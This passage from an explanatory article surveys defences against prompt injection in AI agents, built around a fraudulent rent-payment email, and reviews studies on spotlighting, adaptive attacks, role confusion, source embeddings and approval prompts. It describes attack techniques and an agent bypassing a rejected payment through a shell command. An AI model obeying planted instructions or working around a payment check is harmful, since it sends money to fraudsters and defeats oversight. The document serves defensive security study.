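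PPMF's source check wouldn't catch all of these errors. Cerruti and colleagues point out that a permission can come from the right person but have the wrong scope or have expired. If finance lets Dana's assistant pay one invoice but the note reads "all invoices", a label naming finance as the source is correct but doesn't stop the assistant from paying the others.

A company should therefore keep the original permission messages and run the payment check against them, using the agent's notes only to find those messages. The gate for user messages already works much the same way within one session.

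### Hand-overs between agents and components

A label must also be kept when one agent passes work to another. In the 78 Claude Code sub-agent sessions that Fei and colleagues examined, the lead agent wrote the sub-agent's first request, and the harness delivered it under the user tag. A policy based on that request would follow text written by a model, even before any compaction. The gate's design could cover such requests, but Fei and colleagues haven't measured its effect on them.

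Components that don't use a model can lose labels too. *CONTINUITY* gives the example of a payment to a merchant identified by a short name. After a policy check approves the payment, a small program called an adapter replaces the name with a bank account number. If the adapter is faulty or compromised, it can insert the attacker's account. The adapter has a valid signing key and the payment tool is permitted, so the signature and tool checks both pass, even though nothing connects the approved name to the account that receives the money.

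*CONTINUITY* groups such failures into four kinds. The examples here apply them to Dana's rent.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A required fact disappears | The adapter drops the identifier of the register entry |
| Authority grows | A sub-agent asked to look up a payee also gains permission to pay |
| An approval moves to something else | Finance approves one account, and the approval is used for another |
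| An approval outlives its use | The same approval pays October's rent twice |

To prevent this, each component gets a contract that specifies what the component may assume about its input, what it guarantees about its output, which fields it must preserve and which changes it may make. For Dana's payment, the adapter could replace "Harbour Lettings" with the account ending 4417 only if it had a signed statement from the payee register linking that name to that account for this task. It could not change the amount. Just before the payment, a final check traces the whole chain back to a signed grant of authority and issues a single-use permit.

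In tests, *CONTINUITY* prevented all 2,560 attacks and completed all 700 ordinary tasks. The best version with some checks missing allowed harm in 65.6% of attacks. The two founders of the security company ZAST.AI wrote both the system and the faults used to test it, so the tests mainly show that the checks work as designed. They say the results don't estimate the chance of a real attack. The system also relies on the register's statement being correct, so it would pass on the mistyped account ending 4471 just as it would the right one.

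When evidence is missing, *CONTINUITY* rejects the action or refers it to a person, as it did with all 200 unclear tasks in its tests. This differs from Windows, which treats an unmarked file as safe. If the adapter dropped the register's identifier from Dana's rent payment, the payment would wait for someone in finance, even though the account ending 4417 was correct.

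## What if a label is ignored?

Even if the notice reaches the payment step with its correct label, "external, sender unverified", the label has no effect unless something acts on it. The model can consider the label when it chooses its next step, the harness can refuse a tool call because of it, and a person can look at it before approving a payment, but any of them can also ignore it.

### Marking outside text for the model

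Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) tried to make the source of a text hard for a model to overlook. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, they had the harness alter outside text before it entered the prompt. They used the system prompt to explain the alteration and to tell the model never to follow instructions in the altered text. They tried three versions of this method.

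| Version | What the harness does | "Please pay the rent" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a symbol at each end | `<<Please pay the rent>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a symbol | `Please^pay^the^rent` |
| Encoding | Converts the text to base64 | `UGxlYXNlIHBheSB0aGUgcmVudA==` |

In an early test, Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, the attack worked in 50–60% of cases. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo often made mistakes when it decoded the text, though GPT-4 decoded it well.

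These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and the attack was very simple. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can close the marked passage early and continue outside it. They also warned that an attack written without spaces would evade simple datamarking. They suggested using a random marker for each request, so that an attacker would have to guess it. With five characters drawn from a set of 32, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 32⁵, or about 1 in 34 million.

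They also admitted that they didn't know why the method worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation from a similar defence, which inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases, so the model was less likely to treat those phrases as commands. If that is right, spotlighting worked more by disrupting the planted text than by identifying its source. It would do little about Dana's notice, because the model has to read the account number through the markers to summarise the notice.

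### Attackers who adapt

An attacker can keep changing the planted text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Spotlighting let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. They then used an automated search, in which a language model varied the planted text and a program kept and developed the highest-scoring versions. More than 95% of these attacks succeeded against spotlighting. The more than 500 participants in a competition produced another 265 successful attacks on it.

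Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, did no better against the search. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. In Dana's case, the attacker could write in the notice that the assistant must update the payee record before it can send the rent. Reminding the assistant to pay the rent wouldn't help, because the planted step appears to serve that goal.

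The 95% figure doesn't directly measure datamarking or encoding, because Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as adding delimiters, the version that Hines and colleagues advised against. But an attacker can run the same search against any fixed transformation, so it would be unwise to assume that the other versions would resist it.

Training a model to respect the markers hasn't solved the problem either. StruQ separates instructions from data with reserved markers and trains the model to ignore commands in the data, but Nasr and colleagues defeated it in every case they tried. Meta SecAlign, a model trained for the same purpose, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% of those adapted to the defence. Many attacks on these defences imitated a system message.

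### How a model judges who is speaking

Imitation may work because models identify a speaker largely by how the text sounds. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using probes, which are simple classifiers that make predictions from the numbers a network computes for each token.

Text under the user tag usually sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could confuse style with role. Ye and colleagues therefore put the same passages of ordinary web text under five tags: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. A probe trained on these passages could learn only how the tags changed the model's internal state. It could then estimate which role the model had assigned to each token in any other text.

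They applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it processed a conversation about gardening. The table shows how strongly the probes registered passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning.

| Tags around the conversation | Average probability of "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything under the user tag | 85% |

The tags made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues then took 200 real conversations and put the users' words under the tool tag, where planted commands usually arrive. In four open models, the words still registered as user text with 76–88% probability, and as tool output with no more than 20% probability.

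To test whether this affects behaviour, researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated that the following text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Framings that attributed the text to the user were 24% of the total, but they made up all of the 5% that registered most strongly as user text.

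On its own, that correlation doesn't prove that confusion about the speaker causes the failures, because a framing can also make a command more persuasive in other ways. An experiment by Ye and colleagues is more convincing. They wrote fake reasoning in a model's own style and added it to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% when they reworded the same argument to remove the style. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

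Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist known attacks mostly by recognising them, and do not reliably identify who is speaking. They probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the conclusion may not apply to the largest current ones. If it does, ordinary letters could cause errors too. A model could treat "please pay the rent" in a letter from Dana's landlord as Dana's own instruction, because Dana might write the same words.

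### What a written source line achieves

A line that states the source in words might work better than a terse role tag. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a line in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. They built 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next tool call. They added one claim to each task and compared two versions of the prompt that differed only in the claim's stated source, which was "TRUSTED_CURRENT" in one and "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL" in the other. The prompt also contained a policy on which sources could determine the action.

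Across five open-weight models, changing a claim's stated source changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases where the claim competed with the right action and 1.7% of cases where it supported that action. For example, if the user wanted to exchange an item, a competing claim was an instruction to cancel the order.

A changed choice isn't necessarily a worse one, so the error rates are easier to interpret.

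| Claim added to the prompt | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Competing claim marked trusted | 12.2% |
| Competing claim marked untrusted | 9.5% |

The competing claim added 5.5 percentage points of errors when labeled trusted and 2.8 when labeled untrusted, so the untrusted label roughly halved the effect. Some of the errors with the trusted label are debatable, because the policy allowed the agent to rely on that claim.

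The models' internal scores show the same pattern. Liao and colleagues measured each model's support for the right action in log-odds, summed over the answer's tokens. A competing claim lowered the score by 2.08 when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted, although a claim that the policy ruled out should have had no effect. For a one-token answer, these drops would divide the odds of the right action by about eight and about three, respectively.

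An untrusted competing claim led to errors in 14.9% of cases on average without a written policy, and in 9.5% with one. The effect varied greatly between models. Mistral Small's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's rose slightly.

A model can also answer correctly and still be susceptible to the wrong source. In one task, a user asked for two bags on a flight, while an outdated note mentioned four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the user's statement, the model chose four, and when they removed the note as well, it chose two again. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons. If compaction dropped the register entry from Dana's context, an assistant that had been paying the right account might switch to the one in the notice.

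Liao and colleagues deliberately filled their tasks with conflicting evidence, so these rates don't measure how often deployed agents go wrong. The task labels are also open to dispute, since a panel of outside annotators agreed with only 78.9% of the original ones. The source line was ordinary text in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test a separate channel, such as the harness's own records.

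The two studies are consistent, even though models mostly disregarded tags in one and partly heeded a source line in the other. A source line is a statement in plain words, like the framings that claimed to come from the user, and models respond to such statements. This is why a genuine warning helps, and a forged one can work for the same reason.

### A signal that text can't imitate

Hines and colleagues compared the problem with early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as voices. Callers who imitated the tones could make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Language models had no such channel in 2024, but researchers have since tried to add one.

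The first attempt, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, changes what enters the network. The application supplies a number for each token's source, and the model adds a vector for that number to the token's usual one:

input = vector(token) + vector(source)

The application gives each word a number that marks its source as the system prompt, the user, outside data or the model's own output. An attacker can choose the words in a document but not the numbers the application gives them. For Llama 3 8B, this adds only four vectors of 4,096 values each. The model learns what the vectors mean during fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples.

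Wu and colleagues compared this with special separator tokens in Llama 2 13B, testing both with planted commands to print the word "hacked". The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed, averaged over four attack types.

| Training examples | Position of the attack | Separator tokens | Source vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the document | 50.6 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary | Both ends | 50.7 | 61.1 |
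| Including attacks | End of the document | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Including attacks | Both ends | 82.9 | 90.3 |

The source vectors helped in every row without making the model noticeably less useful. But with ordinary training, at least a third of these simple attacks still succeeded. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt. They tested only single-turn conversations and models of up to 13 billion parameters.

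The Provenance-Aware Transformer of Zhang and colleagues, which labels every token with its origin, goes further by changing attention. It adds a bias to the score that determines how much one token draws on another:

score(i, j) = match(i, j) + B(source of i, source of j)

Here token i draws on token j. When i comes from the assistant or the user and j comes from outside, B starts as a large negative number, which training then adjusts. The model converts scores to weights with an exponential, so a bias of −5, for example, would multiply the outside token's weight by about 0.007 before the model rescales the weights to add up to one.

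Zhang and colleagues tested this on three sets of attacks that differed from the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

| Version of the model | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Fine-tuned without source labels | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned with source labels | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

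Fine-tuning alone accounted for much of the improvement, but the finished model depended on the attention bias for nearly all its protection. When the researchers switched the bias off, 68–90% of attacks succeeded, far more than against the original model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on this model, which use its gradients to find a string that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The success rate fell from 50.7% to 1.4% for one attack and from 48.4% to 1.6% for the other. These results are encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching directly over text or using human attackers. Those methods broke spotlighting, and Zhang and colleagues don't report results for either.

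The bigger problem is that the training examples with attacks put the outside label only on the planted instruction and treat the document around it as permitted text. A real harness can't identify which sentence an attacker planted, and if it could, it could delete that sentence.

For Dana's notice, the harness would have to give the whole email one label. If it used the outside label, the model would largely disregard the email and probably couldn't summarise it. If it used the permitted label, the bias wouldn't affect the account number. Zhang and colleagues accept that their design suppresses legitimate outside text just as strongly as an attack. They suggest using finer labels or pairing a weaker bias with a separate detector. In their test of usefulness, the new model did about as well as the original, or better, for three of the four base models. But the test used general requests,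 so it doesn't show whether a model can still work with a document it largely disregards.

### Software that has the label but doesn't use it

Ordinary code can easily tell a label from a sentence that imitates one. When it ignores a label, that is usually because nobody has written a rule that acts on it. The trial mode that let Dana's rent go to the fraudster had the same effect as a missing rule.

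MCP's tool annotations, the hints servers provide about their tools, are a wider example. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that clients mainly used them to decide when to ask for confirmation. No client showed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. Most clients treated a server as trustworthy because the user had installed it. Many servers omitted the hints, and clients differed in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults. The closest feature in wide use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on. Some clients may have improved since then.

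An agent can also bypass a working check on one tool by using another. Suppose the payment tool rejects the account ending 9082, but the agent can also run commands on a machine that holds the company's banking key. It could then write a short program that contacts the bank directly. It might do this because it follows planted instructions, or because it mistakes the rejection for a technical fault and looks for a workaround. The harness would receive a string of code with no "account" argument for the check to examine.

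A similar gap made the Google Calendar attack mentioned earlier possible. The calendar server delivered the planted text, but a separate tool did the damage by running code on the user's computer. According to the Model Context Protocol post, a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to a command shell leak data, whether the shell came through MCP or was built into the application.

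Dana's company should therefore list every route by which its assistant could cause a payment.

| Route | What the payment check can examine | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | The account number | Check its source before the tool runs |
| Shell command that contacts the bank | Nothing | Keep the banking key off the machine and block the bank's address |
| Browser logged in to the bank | Nothing | Keep the agent's browser logged out |
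| Email that asks finance to pay | Nothing | Have finance compare the account with the register |

The safest place for the check is one that every automated payment has to pass through, such as a payment service that alone holds the banking key. Then a forgotten tool can't bypass the check, because it can't move money without that service.

### What a person sees before approving

If the harness isn't sure about a payment, it can ask a person. A typical request might show only the action itself:

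```
Pay this month's rent to Harbour Lettings,
account ending 9082?
```

The text-only bound applies to people as well as to software, so someone who sees only this prompt would have to remember the landlord's old account or look it up. The harness already has the missing facts and could show them:

```
Pay this month's rent to Harbour Lettings?
Account requested:    ending 9082
Source:               email, sender unverified
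Account in register:  ending 4417
```

Ordinary code should build this prompt from the provenance store. If the assistant wrote it, the source might become "the landlord's new account", as in the compaction summary. The prompt should also keep outside text visibly separate from the harness's own statements. Otherwise a fraudster could call himself "Harbour Lettings (checked by finance)" and make it look as if the company had written that.

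The extra lines help only if the approver reads them, and frequent requests discourage reading, as Kolluri and colleagues warned. Skipping the lines is understandable when almost every request is legitimate. If a company asks for approval of all 500 payments in a month and one is fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time. Months can pass in which careful reading wouldn't change any decision.

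Now suppose the harness lets payments through when the account matches the register and asks the approver only about the rest. If that leaves five payments a month and one is fraudulent, each request has a one in five chance of being the fraud, and the approver has enough time to investigate all five.

As with endorsement, the request should go to finance instead of Dana. When an account fails the source check, the harness could replace the "Approve" button with the landlord's phone number on file and a prompt for the result of the call.
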